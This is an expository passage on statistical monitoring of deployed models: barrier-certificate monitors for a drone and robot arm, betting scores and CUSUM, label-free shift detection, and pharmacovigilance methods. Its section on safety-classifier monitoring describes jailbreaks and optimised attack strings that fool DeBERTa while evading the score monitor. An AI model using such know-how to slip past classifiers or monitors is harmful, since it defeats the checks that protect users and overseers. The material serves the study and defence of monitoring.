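The drone in the warehouse has a certificate that rests on a theorem, so there is no error rate to count. Instead, the theorem sets three conditions for the barrier function B, the danger score of each state x of the drone (its position, speed and so on):

- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere;
- B(x) ≥ 1 outside the safe region;
- E[B(next state) | x] ≤ B(x) inside the safe region.

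If all three hold, a drone that starts at x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). A 99 percent guarantee from the middle of an aisle therefore means that B is 0.01 there, and a 90 percent guarantee beside the shelves means that B is 0.10. The proof again uses Ville's inequality. The ratio B(x)/B(x₀) starts at 1 and does not rise on average. The drone can leave the safe region only if this ratio reaches 1/B(x₀), which happens with probability at most B(x₀).

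The developer can check the first two conditions by examining the function. The third depends on how the drone really moves, so it can fail if someone changes the payload or the air currents. Cao and colleagues monitor it with a bet on the change in B at each step:

factor = 1 + λ(B(next state) − B(current state)).

If the condition holds, the average change is zero or negative, and the score is an e-process for the same reason as before. The bet can be at most 1/B(current state), so the score can't become negative even if B drops to zero.

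The size of each bet depends on recent changes. The monitor divides a sum of past changes by a sum of their squares, and in both sums it multiplies the old total by 0.92 at every step, so older changes fade. If the result is negative, it bets nothing. Otherwise it bets that amount, up to a maximum of 100 or 1/B, whichever is smaller. Here are the first four steps of an imaginary flight from the middle of an aisle:

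| Step | B | Change | Bet λ, set beforehand | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | | | | 1 |
| 1 | 0.015 | +0.005 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.012 | −0.003 | 66.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.018 | +0.006 | 50.0 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.022 | +0.004 | 55.6 | 1.22 | 1.27 |

The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent per flight. Cao and colleagues allow the threshold to vary during the flight. A "patient" threshold starts higher and falls to 20, which suits a drone that wobbles after take-off. An "impatient" one starts lower and rises to 20, so it can catch faults sooner, but in their benchmarks it raised the false-alarm limit from 5 to 13.6 percent.

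#### Benchmark results

They ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting points. For two systems with valid barrier functions and the constant threshold, the highest alarm rate from any starting point was 0.9 percent. They then added a disturbance to one of these systems, which made its barrier function invalid. The alarm rate rose above 5 percent for 82 percent of the starting points. With a simpler monitor that tracks B(x)/B(x₀) directly, it rose above 5 percent for only 18 percent of them. For a third system, whose learned barrier function was invalid from the start, the corresponding figures were 79 and 24 percent.

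An alarm from this monitor means that the certificate is no longer supported, but it does not predict an accident. In the disturbed system, with the patient threshold, 47 percent of the runs raised an alarm, but none left the safe region. The proof no longer applied because the third condition had failed in some places.

Accidents can also happen without an alarm. Suppose a drone starts beside the shelves, where B is 0.10, and B climbs steadily to 1 as the drone crashes. For a steady climb, no permitted sequence of bets can multiply the score by more than 1/0.10, or 10, so the score can't reach the 20 needed for an alarm. The certificate allows up to one flight in ten from that spot to leave the safe region, so one crash is not enough to refute it at the 5 percent level.

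#### The robot arm

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π₀.₅, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced six faults, such as rotated commands or a constant force on the hand, and ran 180 faulty trials. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of these trials without intervention, compared with 19 when the alarm was set to stop the arm. The monitor's calculations took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step, less than 1 percent of the 50 milliseconds between commands.

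The result of 19 came from the impatient threshold. Cao and colleagues set α to 10 percent, but their theorem only limits this threshold's false-alarm rate to about 27 percent. With the constant threshold, which keeps the 10 percent limit, the arm left the workspace in 40 trials. The 30 fault-free trials produced no alarms, which is encouraging but still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10 percent. The barrier functions were learned from just 20 fault-free runs per task and were not proven valid, so some alarms may have come from a faulty barrier function rather than a fault in the arm.

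In some trials the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to stop it. Stopping the arm also didn't help it complete its task, which it did in 10 faulty trials with the monitor and 12 without it. Cao and colleagues then used data from separate faulty runs to correct the arm's commands. With this correction, the arm completed its task in 101 of the 180 trials and left the workspace once.

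### The cost of a long good record

With λ = 1.02, the logarithm of the filter's betting score rises by 0.693 after a miss and falls by 0.0206 after a catch. These are the same steps as in the CUSUM for a rise in the miss rate from 2 to 4 percent, but the logarithm isn't reset to zero when it falls below zero. A long record with few misses can therefore lower the score so far that later evidence of a higher miss rate takes years to raise it again.

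Suppose the filter misses exactly 2 percent of 10,000 labelled requests. The logarithm of the score changes by an average of

0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0206 = −0.0063

per request, so it loses about 63 units in total. If the miss rate then jumps to 4 percent, the logarithm gains 0.0079 per request. It has to recover the 63 units and then gain another 3.0, which is ln 20. That takes about 8,400 requests, whereas a fresh score that began at the moment of the change would need about 380.

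A better filter makes the delay longer. At a miss rate of 0.7 percent, the score falls by 156 units over the 10,000 requests, and detecting the later jump takes about 20,000 requests, or nearly four years at 100 labels a week. Timans and colleagues derive the general result that, in the worst case, the delay grows in proportion to the time before the change.

#### Adaptive bets

The company can avoid most of this loss by not betting while the filter is doing well. Timans and colleagues set the bet from the observed average loss m and its variance s²:

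λ = (m − ε) / (s² + (m − ε)²).

They bet nothing when m is below the limit, and they never bet more than half the maximum. At an observed miss rate of 0.7 percent the bet is zero, so the score does not change. At 4 percent the bet is about 0.5, half the ideal size, but the score still grows about four-fifths as fast as it would with the ideal bet.

The bet must be based on recent data, however. Suppose the rate jumps to 4 percent after 10,000 requests at 0.7 percent. If m is the average over the whole record, it takes another 6,500 requests to reach the limit. Betting starts only then, and the alarm comes about 9,000 requests after the jump. If m is the average over only the latest 1,000 requests, the alarm comes roughly 1,050 requests after the jump.

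Timans and colleagues found a similar difference in data from a ship's gas turbine that gradually wore out. The delay was 1,416 steps with the full record, 394 with a memory of 50 steps, and 416 with a memory of 10 steps. In the disturbed benchmark of Cao and colleagues, B fell for many steps before the disturbance began, and fixed bets lost evidence then.

Forgetting old data is safe if it affects only the size of the next bet, because that bet still depends only on the past. But dropping old factors from the score amounts to restarting the test, so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms over the whole deployment.

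### Restarts and two kinds of guarantee

Cao and colleagues restart their score at the beginning of each flight or trial. This suits a machine that works in separate episodes, but the 5 percent limit on false alarms then applies to each episode. A company that flies 100 drones a day could average up to five false alarms a day. To cap the total, it could halve the limit with each flight, but the threshold for the twentieth flight would then be about 21 million.

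For a continuous stream, the company can start a new score at every request. With fixed bets, this is the CUSUM method. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that Lorden's guarantee, an average run length of at least 1/α, also holds for their test if the company starts a new copy at every request. But with their confidence bounds, the monitor has to keep every copy running, so computing time grows with the square of the number of cases.

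Adding the scores also works, and a threshold of γ then gives an average run length of at least γ, for the same reason as in the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. Statisticians call this kind of monitor an e-detector. It extends the Shiryaev–Roberts rule to cases where the company can't specify the distributions before and after the change.

A limit on the average run length differs from a limit on the lifetime probability of a false alarm. A single score with a threshold of 20 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. An e-detector with the same threshold is only guaranteed to average at least 20 requests between false alarms, so it needs a much higher threshold. Even then, it will eventually raise a false alarm if the miss rate is exactly 2 percent.

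The company can also restart without giving up the lifetime limit, by dividing its initial stake of 1 among the tests. Suppose it starts a new test every 100 requests and gives the kth test a share of 6/(π²k²). These shares add up to 1, so the combined score is still an e-process. The stake of a test that starts after 10,000 requests must grow by a factor of about 336,000 to raise the alarm. But the delay grows with the logarithm of that factor, so the alarm comes after only about 1,600 requests.

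The table compares the options for a filter that misses 0.7 percent of 10,000 requests and then 4 percent. The delays ignore random fluctuations.

| Monitor | Requests until the alarm | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bet, never restarted | 20,000 | 5 percent over the lifetime |
| Adaptive bet based on the full record | 9,000 | 5 percent over the lifetime |
| Adaptive bet based on the latest 1,000 requests | 1,050 | 5 percent over the lifetime |
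| New fixed bet every 100 requests, with a divided stake | 1,600 | 5 percent over the lifetime |
| New fixed bet at every request (CUSUM) | 1,740 | average run length of at least 1 million |

The adaptive bet with a short memory does best here partly because the filter starts well below its limit. At a miss rate of exactly 2 percent, random fluctuations would sometimes trigger losing bets, and the adaptive bet would lose two or three units over 10,000 requests, still far less than the 63 units that the fixed bet loses.

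Which promise the company needs depends partly on what it does after an alarm. If it permanently withdraws the filter, a lifetime limit makes sense, because it can act on only one alarm. If it retests the filter and then restarts monitoring, an average run length is easier to plan around. Over a fixed period, the two can be nearly equivalent. At 100 labels a week, the company checks 52,000 requests in ten years. Each test in the CUSUM has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm in those ten years is at most 5.2 percent.

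## Monitoring when correct answers arrive late or never

The charts and betting scores described so far need a steady supply of labels. A bank that predicts defaults may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and the company with the request filter has to pay someone to read each request. Inputs and model outputs cost nothing extra and arrive immediately, so several research groups have tried to monitor errors with few labels or none.

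### Two worlds that look the same

Without labels or further assumptions, nobody can tell whether the filter's miss rate has risen. In two hypothetical worlds, the filter receives the same million requests and gives each one the same score. In World A, it misses 0.7 percent of harmful requests. In World B, the company has rewritten its policy so that the chemical questions from the earlier example count as harmful, which raises the miss rate to 3.6 percent.

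Take any monitor that uses only the requests, the scores and perhaps some random numbers, and let T be the time of its alarm. All of its data are the same in both worlds, so

P(T ≤ n in World A) = P(T ≤ n in World B), for every n.

The monitor sees the same traffic in World A, where an alarm would be false, as in World B, where it would be correct. If the monitor has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in World A, it therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of detecting the expired certificate in World B. More traffic doesn't help, and neither do labels from before deployment, because they are also the same in both worlds. A language model that judges the requests helps only if someone gives it the new policy, in which case it is a source of labels.

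Every method therefore has to add either an assumption or some labels:

| Method | Labels after deployment | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Track the mix of classes | None | Inputs within each class look the same as before |
| Predict the errors | None | New errors occur where the predictor expects them, and its false warnings do not become more common |
| Compare several models | None | The correct answer to a given input does not change |
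| Correct predictions with labels | Some | The labelled cases are a random sample of current ones |

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) deals with the first case. Suppose the filter blocks 99.3 percent of harmful requests and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. If it starts to block 1.092 percent of all traffic, then 1 percent of the traffic must be harmful. This calculation assumes that the miss rate is still 0.7 percent, so it can't test a certificate that limits the miss rate, but it could test one that limits how many harmful requests get through per million.

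### Predicting the errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors from its inputs. This can be easier than the original task because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of case that the first handles badly.

The obvious next step would be to average the predicted errors as if they were real. Because the predictions are often poor, Amoukou and colleagues use only their order. On labelled data, they choose one cutoff for a large true error and another for a large predicted error, and they flag every case above the second cutoff. They try many pairs of cutoffs and discard any pair for which 20 percent or more of the flags are mistaken. From the rest, they keep the pair that flags the largest share of the truly bad cases. After deployment, they rely on an inequality:

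share of large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake.

Flags can be counted without labels, but identifying the mistaken ones requires them. Amoukou and colleagues therefore take the share of mistaken flags from the original labelled data and assume that it hasn't risen. They add confidence bounds that stay valid however often the results are checked.

Suppose the second model flags 8 percent of cases at first, including 1.5 percentage points by mistake, and later flags 14 percent. If the mistaken flags are still at 1.5 points, at least 12.5 percent of cases now have large errors. But if the extra flags come from an unfamiliar dialect that the first model handles well, the alarm is false. In the researchers' tests, the assumption that mistaken flags do not increase held about half the time. When it failed, the increase was often less than one percentage point.

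This assumption protects only against false alarms. It holds in World B because the number of mistaken flags doesn't rise. But the total number of flags doesn't change either, so there is no alarm.

In the largest experiment, they trained models on data with most of one group removed, then gradually brought the group back. Across about 7,300 such shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83 percent of the harmful ones, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67 percent, with 41 percent of alarms false. They judged each method against a version of itself that had the true labels. Detection was weaker for natural changes, which they tested by training income models on one US state's 2014 census data and applying them to other states and later years. The method detected 48 percent of these harmful shifts, with 1.9 percent of its alarms false, while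 averaging detected 1 percent.

The census result is probably the better guide for the filter. In another experiment, the harmful shift was a rise in photographs of blond men, and the second model had learned from a random sample that already included some. New slang, however, would be missing from the filter's labelled data, so a second model would have no examples of the filter failing on it.

### Disagreement among models

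Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement as a substitute for error. If several models fit the training data equally well but give different answers to new inputs, the training data don't settle those cases, and the deployed model may be getting them wrong. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. Train a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over its outputs, so that one can draw many slightly different sets of answers from it.
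2. Take a batch of ordinary inputs, draw many sets of answers, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's main answers. Repeat this for many batches to find the normal range.
3. After deployment, calculate the same number for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is above the 90th percentile of the normal range.

The proofs for D3M cover yes-or-no classification and assume that the rule for correct answers stays the same. D3M would therefore miss the change in World B, where every set of answers reflects the old policy.

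The table shows, by batch size, how often D3M detected each of three shifts known to make models worse.

| Shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease data from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The drop from 38 to 25 percent shows how noisy the method is. With 20 heart disease cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 28 points between training runs. Detectron, an older method based on disagreement, did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it requires keeping the training data and retraining models at every check.

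D3M also did well on hospital records, where the task was to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 kept its performance in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, performance fell and D3M detected the change. Still, the 90th percentile allows a false alarm in one batch out of ten, so a hospital that tested a batch every day would get one about every ten days.

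### A few labels and many predictions

With some labels, a company no longer has to assume anything about how its model fails. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Guangyi Zhang and colleagues, uses a second model to label most of the cases and a few real labels to correct it. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

(average error on unlabelled cases, according to the second model) + (average of true error minus predicted error on labelled cases).

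Suppose a judge model checks 15,000 of a chatbot's answers and marks 12 percent as wrong. People check another 1,000 and find 14 percent wrong, while the judge marks only 11 percent of those same answers as wrong. The judge's rate is 3 points too low on the answers people checked, so adding 3 points to the original 12 percent gives a corrected estimate of 15 percent. On average, this correction removes the judge's bias, however inaccurate the judge is. In World B, reviewers would apply the new policy and the correction would grow.

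A good judge makes the estimate more precise. If the judge and the reviewers disagree on 5 percent of answers, the standard error is about 0.75 points, compared with 1.1 points for the 1,000 human labels alone. Reaching 0.75 points with human labels alone would take about 2,100 of them.

The improvement in detection speed was smaller. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to images, and the average error rate since deployment passed its limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In another experiment, a language model began to receive questions that it could not answer. The average error rate passed its limit at step 280. Their monitor raised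 an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor did so at about step 530.

The difference is small partly because a correction can push an individual estimate below 0 or above 1, so the confidence bounds must allow for a wider range. With a poor judge, the method can be slower than using the labels alone. The researchers therefore reduce the judge's weight when its recent verdicts have been uninformative. This brought the alarm forward by about 19 steps for the weakest judge and 11 for the strongest. The default settings allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, which is probably too high for most companies. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

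### Watching a safety classifier's scores

In June 2026, Leong tested a simpler monitor, which tracks only the scores that a safety classifier gives. The study used four classifiers: two small ones, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two large ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

- paraphrased harmful requests;
- requests in Singlish, a Singaporean mixture of English and other languages;
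- harmful text inside long harmless documents;
- real jailbreaks, which are prompts that people wrote to get around a model's safeguards;
- harmful requests with an added string of characters that a computer had optimised to fool DeBERTa.

The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of scores below the same cutoff. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 harmless streams, recorded the largest distance in each, and used the 97th percentile of those 50 distances.

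All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm. Leong counted a run as a success only if the alarm came after the change and a matching harmless stream raised none. By this standard, 86.8 percent of runs succeeded. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The false-alarm rate on harmless streams ranged from 2 percent for Text-Moderation to 9.5 percent for DeBERTa. In a separate test with DeBERTa, adding other harmless traffic, such as code and creative writing, raised the rate from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6 percent.

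These results are only weak evidence that the monitor can detect an expired certificate. As Leong points out, the streams changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed and set off the alarm. The long documents were also a poor test, because the software kept only the first 1,000 characters and often cut off the harmful part.

Leong also ran a small test of the failure that matters most for the filter. It used 22 attacks that had successfully fooled DeBERTa, and the monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The successful attacks had scores close to those of harmless prompts, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect. (The software cut the attack string from 4 of the 22, so those 4 no longer fooled DeBERTa.)

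#### The attempt to restore coverage

After an alarm, Leong's system is meant to make the classifier reliable again without new labels. It gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set should contain the correct answer 90 percent of the time, a percentage called the coverage. To adjust for the change in prompts, the system gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new prompts. It estimates the resemblance by training a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones using their embeddings.

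For three of the four classifiers, the simple model separated old and new prompts perfectly. Every old example therefore received the same minimum weight, so there was no real adjustment. Llama Guard's coverage on paraphrased requests had fallen from 89 to 17.5 percent, and the adjustment raised it only to 19 percent. On the same kind of request, the adjustment raised DeBERTa's coverage from 39.5 to 78.5 percent.

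Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made the separation imperfect, which raised coverage on the jailbreaks from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this fix on the other kinds of prompt. The results also come without a guarantee, partly because the theory behind the weights requires the correct answers to depend on the inputs in the same way before and after the change, but the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful.

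### Spending a label budget

If labels are scarce, a company has to decide when to buy them. Ginart and colleagues compared three policies. The first labels a batch of cases at regular intervals. The second labels a batch only when a detector finds an anomaly in the inputs or in the model's confidence. The third, their own MLDemon, labels cases at a minimum regular rate and labels more when the anomaly score is high. It can also label less often when the estimated accuracy is far from the acceptable limit.

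The researchers tested the policies on eight streams of data, including emails, weather records and photographs of faces. For each policy, they measured how the monitoring error fell as the number of labels grew. MLDemon had the best trade-off between error and labels in 19 of 24 comparisons and was never more than 18 percent worse than the best policy. The policy of labelling only after anomalies usually did better than the regular schedule, but it was at least 90 percent worse than the best policy in seven comparisons.

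The theory explains why regular labels are valuable. Suppose the accuracy can change by at most Δ per case, and the company wants to know it to within ε. A batch needs roughly 1/ε² labels to be that precise. The accuracy can move by ε after ε/Δ cases, so the company then needs a new batch. The share of cases to label is therefore about

(1/ε²) ÷ (ε/Δ) = Δ/ε³.

If accuracy can change by up to 0.1 percentage points per 1,000 cases, estimating it to within 5 points takes about 8 labels per 1,000 cases, ignoring constants, and estimating it to within 2.5 points takes eight times as many. Ginart and colleagues proved that no policy can use substantially fewer labels in the worst case. They also proved that labelling only after a detector flags an anomaly has no useful worst-case guarantee, however good the detector and however slow the drift. In World B, for example, that policy would never request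 a label.

A company with adversaries should also choose the cases at random, because an attacker who learned a regular schedule could avoid it.

#### Skipping labels when all is well

Banerjee and Veeravalli developed a version of CUSUM, a quickest-detection method, that skips some observations when they are expensive. When a good result takes the sum below zero, the company stops labelling and raises the sum at a fixed rate until it reaches zero, then resumes labelling. The skipped cases never push the sum above zero, so they don't cause extra false alarms.

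If the filter catches a harmful request when the sum is zero, the sum falls to −0.0206. If the sum then recovers by 0.00206 per request, the company skips ten requests before it labels another. After a miss, the sum is positive, and the company labels every request until the sum falls below zero again. While the miss rate is 0.7 percent, the company labels about 12 percent of harmful requests. If the rate jumps to 4 percent, skipping adds roughly 500 requests to the delay of 1,740. The longer delay is worth accepting if labels are expensive and requests are plentiful.

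#### From labels to days

Suppose reviewers label 200 harmful requests a day. CUSUM needs 1,740 labels to detect a rise in the filter's miss rate from 2 to 4 percent, so if labels arrive immediately, the alarm comes after about nine days. If each label arrives 30 days after the request, the alarm comes after about 39 days. With 1,000 harmful requests a day, the filter misses about 350 of them before the alarm if there is no delay, and about 1,550 if there is. Doubling the number of labels a day would bring the alarm forward from day 39 to day 34, while halving the delay would bring it forward to day 24.

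Labels can also arrive at different speeds. If victims report misses within a day but routine reviews take a month, the first labels will make the filter look much worse than it is. The company can avoid this bias by waiting until it has all the labels for a given day's requests, but this delays the alarm.

The nine-day figure also depends on the 200 labelled requests being a fair sample of all harmful ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, reviewers have to read about 200,000 random requests a day to find 200. They could save time by reading every request that the filter blocks or nearly blocks, plus a random one in 1,000 of the rest. Each miss found in that random sample would then have to count as 1,000. Suppose that on a day with 993 catches and 7 misses, 5 of the misses are near the filter's cutoff and 2 are not. On most such days, reviewers find neither of the 2 and estimate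 a miss rate of 0.5 percent. About one day in 500, they find one of them and the estimate jumps to 50 percent. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but the daily estimates are almost useless.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

Some correct answers never arrive because someone acted on the prediction. A prediction's effect on the outcome it predicts is called "performativity." Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, discuss TREWS, a hospital system that predicts septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection. TREWS estimates each patient's risk under standard care. If a doctor responds to a correct warning with antibiotics and the patient recovers, the records contain a warning but no septic shock.

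Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40 percent risk of going into shock and warns their doctors. The doctors treat 80 of them, and for simplicity the treatment always works. Of the 100 patients, 8 go into shock instead of the predicted 40, so an accurate model seems to exaggerate the risk fivefold.

A hospital could look only at patients who received standard care. Of the 20 untreated high-risk patients, 8 go into shock, which matches the prediction. But the overall error rate among untreated patients depends on how many high-risk patients the doctors treat. The model makes an error when it flags a patient as high-risk who doesn't go into shock, or fails to flag one who does. It makes 12 + 45 = 57 errors among 920 untreated patients, or 6.2 percent. If the doctors lose trust in the model and treat only 20 of the high-risk patients, it makes 48 + 45 = 93 errors among 980, or 9.5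 percent. A monitor of the error rate could raise an alarm even though the model hasn't changed. Feng and colleagues also found that this kind of monitoring can greatly delay the detection of real deterioration.

#### Three ways to handle the missing outcomes

Feng and colleagues compare this simple approach with two others. One gives untreated patients extra weight so that they also represent the treated ones. If doctors treat 80 percent of high-risk patients, each untreated one counts five times. The hospital must therefore know the probability of treatment, which changes as doctors gain or lose trust in the model. The weights also become more extreme as the model improves. If doctors treated 98 percent of high-risk patients, each untreated one would count 50 times, and a few outcomes would dominate the result.

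Feng and colleagues prefer to check untreated patients separately at each level of predicted risk. In the example, 40 percent of the untreated high-risk patients go into shock whether doctors treat 20 or 80 of the 100. They built a CUSUM for this comparison, with alarm limits that adjust as the mix of untreated patients changes, and used it to check whether a risk model had deteriorated during the COVID-19 pandemic.

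They prove that the comparison is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctor's decision is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The hospital can relax this condition by also grouping patients by other recorded factors that influence doctors. The second condition allows doctors to use information that isn't in the records, such as how ill a patient looks, but requires the resulting bias to stay constant over time.

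#### The bias that remains

Suppose doctors are good at spotting which high-risk patients most need treatment, so that only 30 percent of the untreated ones go into shock instead of 40. If this 10-point gap stays constant, the hospital can still detect a change in the model's accuracy. But it can't tell whether the model was accurate to begin with, because a model that exaggerates risk could produce the same gap. This method therefore can't check a certificate that sets a fixed limit on the error.

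If the doctors get better at selecting patients for treatment and the observed rate falls to 20 percent, an unchanged model will seem to have deteriorated. Better selection can also hide a real change. If the true risk in this group rises from 40 to 50 percent while the gap between the true risk and the observed rate grows from 10 to 20 points, the observed rate stays at 30 percent and there is no alarm. If the doctors treat every high-risk patient, there are no untreated outcomes to study. The hospital could get some by withholding treatment from a few patients chosen at random, but that would rarely be ethical when the treatment is known to work.

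The request filter has a milder form of this problem, because reviewers can still read and label a request after the filter blocks it. But the filter affects which requests arrive next. If the company bans users whose requests it blocks, the remaining harmful requests will come increasingly from people who know how to get past the filter. The miss rate could then rise above 2 percent even as the total number of misses falls.

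## Signals from reports of harm in drug and vaccine safety

A company that labels few requests may still learn from complaints about the harm its system causes. Drug regulators have long experience with this kind of evidence. They approve a medicine after trials that are too small to reveal rare side effects, then watch for those effects as millions of people take it, a practice called pharmacovigilance. About 17,000 people received the shingles vaccine Shingrix in trials before its approval, according to the FDA (2021). A side effect that affects three people in a million would probably have affected none of them.

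### Voluntary reports and linked records

Anyone in the United States can report an illness after vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The European Union's equivalent for all medicines, EudraVigilance, received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). A report records that someone became ill after taking a product, but the timing may be a coincidence. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) adds that people fail to report many cases, that some diagnoses are unconfirmed, and that the reports don't show how many people received the product. Fifty reports could therefore represent all 50 cases among ten million recipients, or a tenth of 500 cases among one million.

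Linked health records let researchers count how many people received a vaccine and how many of them then fell ill, whether or not anyone suspected the vaccine. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health plans set up in 1990, connects each member's vaccinations to later diagnoses through a study number. By 2013 it covered more than nine million members at a time.

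### Disproportionality

Without a denominator, analysts can still ask whether an illness makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. This is called disproportionality. Take some invented reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system damages nerve cells and causes weakness or paralysis:

| | Guillain–Barré reports | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | 20 | 980 |
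| All other vaccines | 100 | 14,900 |

The reporting odds ratio is

(20 / 980) ÷ (100 / 14,900) = 3.04.

Guillain–Barré syndrome is about three times as common among the new vaccine's reports as among the others, but that doesn't mean the vaccine triples the risk. If a news story makes doctors twice as likely to report the syndrome after the new vaccine, the 20 reports become 40 and the ratio rises to 6.1, though no more people are ill. Under-reporting distorts the ratio only when it is uneven. If people fail to report half of everything, all four numbers halve and the ratio stays at 3.04.

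A large number of minor complaints can also hide a signal. If reports of sore arms double the new vaccine's 980 other reports, the ratio falls to 1.5. Shingrix is a plausible case. Hesse, Shimabukuro and colleagues (2019), in *Postlicensure Safety Surveillance of Recombinant Zoster Vaccine (Shingrix)*, note that 85 percent of the trial participants they describe had local or general reactions, and early analyses of voluntary reports found no disproportionate reporting of any serious event.

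Reports also leave out important details. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, using 21 years of VAERS data, found a ratio of 3.01 for shingles vaccines, based on 55 reports that did not name the brand. The ratio therefore can't be attributed specifically to Shingrix or to Zostavax, the older vaccine that Shingrix replaced. The study treats such results as grounds for further research rather than as estimates of risk.

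Voluntary reports work best when the harm is distinctive and the increase is large. RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, became available to US infants in late 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Health officials suspended the vaccine's use and the manufacturer withdrew it that year, after more than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose. Formal studies found that the risk of intussusception was more than 20 times higher 3 to 14 days after vaccination than in unvaccinated infants.

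### The maximised test

RotaShield was one reason US agencies wanted a faster system. The Vaccine Safety Datalink adopted one in 2005, called rapid cycle analysis. The health plans send small weekly files with the number of people vaccinated and the number with each illness on a list fixed in advance. Researchers compare the observed number of cases, c, with the number they would expect if the vaccine had no effect, μ.

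They first used a test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, which compares no increase in risk with one particular increase, r. For counts of rare events, its score is

c ln r − (r − 1)μ.

Researchers must choose r before they know how harmful the vaccine is. Suppose they expect 200 cases and observe 240. A test for a 20 percent increase gives a score of +3.8, fairly strong evidence of harm. A test for a doubling gives −33.6, overwhelming evidence for no increase, because 240 is much closer to 200 than to 400. Davis recalls that the team reached opposite conclusions about a new childhood vaccine depending on which of these two increases it tested for.

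Martin Kulldorff, a statistician on the project, solved this problem with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It uses whichever increase fits the data best, which is r = c/μ. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the resulting score, which applies when c is larger than μ and is otherwise zero:

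LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ).

The same formula works for the request filter. If reviewers label 200 harmful requests, a miss rate of 2 percent would give 4 expected misses. Suppose they find 10. The score is

(4 − 10) + 10 × ln(10/4) = −6 + 9.16 = 3.16.

A score of 3.16 is a signal only if it reaches a threshold that the team sets in advance to allow for repeated looks at the data. The threshold rises with the planned length of surveillance, measured in expected cases. It is 3.47 for surveillance that ends at 10 expected cases and has a 5 percent chance of ever giving a false signal. The filter's score is below that, so it is not a signal, but an eleventh miss would raise it to 4.13.

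The team could instead have decided at the start to ignore any signal based on fewer than three cases. That rules out some early false signals, so the threshold can fall to 3.06 without raising the overall error rate, and the score of 3.16 would count as a signal. For a true doubling of risk, the rule raises the chance of detection from 68.5 to 73.3 percent, and the average time to a signal hardly changes. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six cases. A team that chose the minimum after seeing the score would lose the 5 percent guarantee.

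MaxSPRT estimates the size of the increase, as the generalised likelihood ratio does, but it doesn't search for a change point. It assumes that any extra risk has been there since the first dose. That assumption is reasonable for a vaccine with a fixed formula. But if a filter works well at first and then gets worse, the good early results delay the signal, as they do for a betting score that the company never restarts.

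### Finding a fair comparison

The score's reliability depends on the expected count. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 vaccine studies that used rapid cycle analysis. About 78 percent used illness rates from earlier years (historical comparators), and 44 percent used other people over the same period (concurrent comparators). Some used both.

Historical rates are available from the first day, but they can mislead if anything else has changed since. When Davis and colleagues tested their system on old data, they expected a newer whooping cough vaccine to cause fewer seizures than the older one, but the data showed the opposite. Recorded seizures had been rising over the years, most likely because the health plans were collecting more complete data, and the newer vaccine came later. The expected result appeared only after the researchers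 adjusted for this trend. An AI company would face the same problem if it made complaints easier to submit in the month it released a new model.

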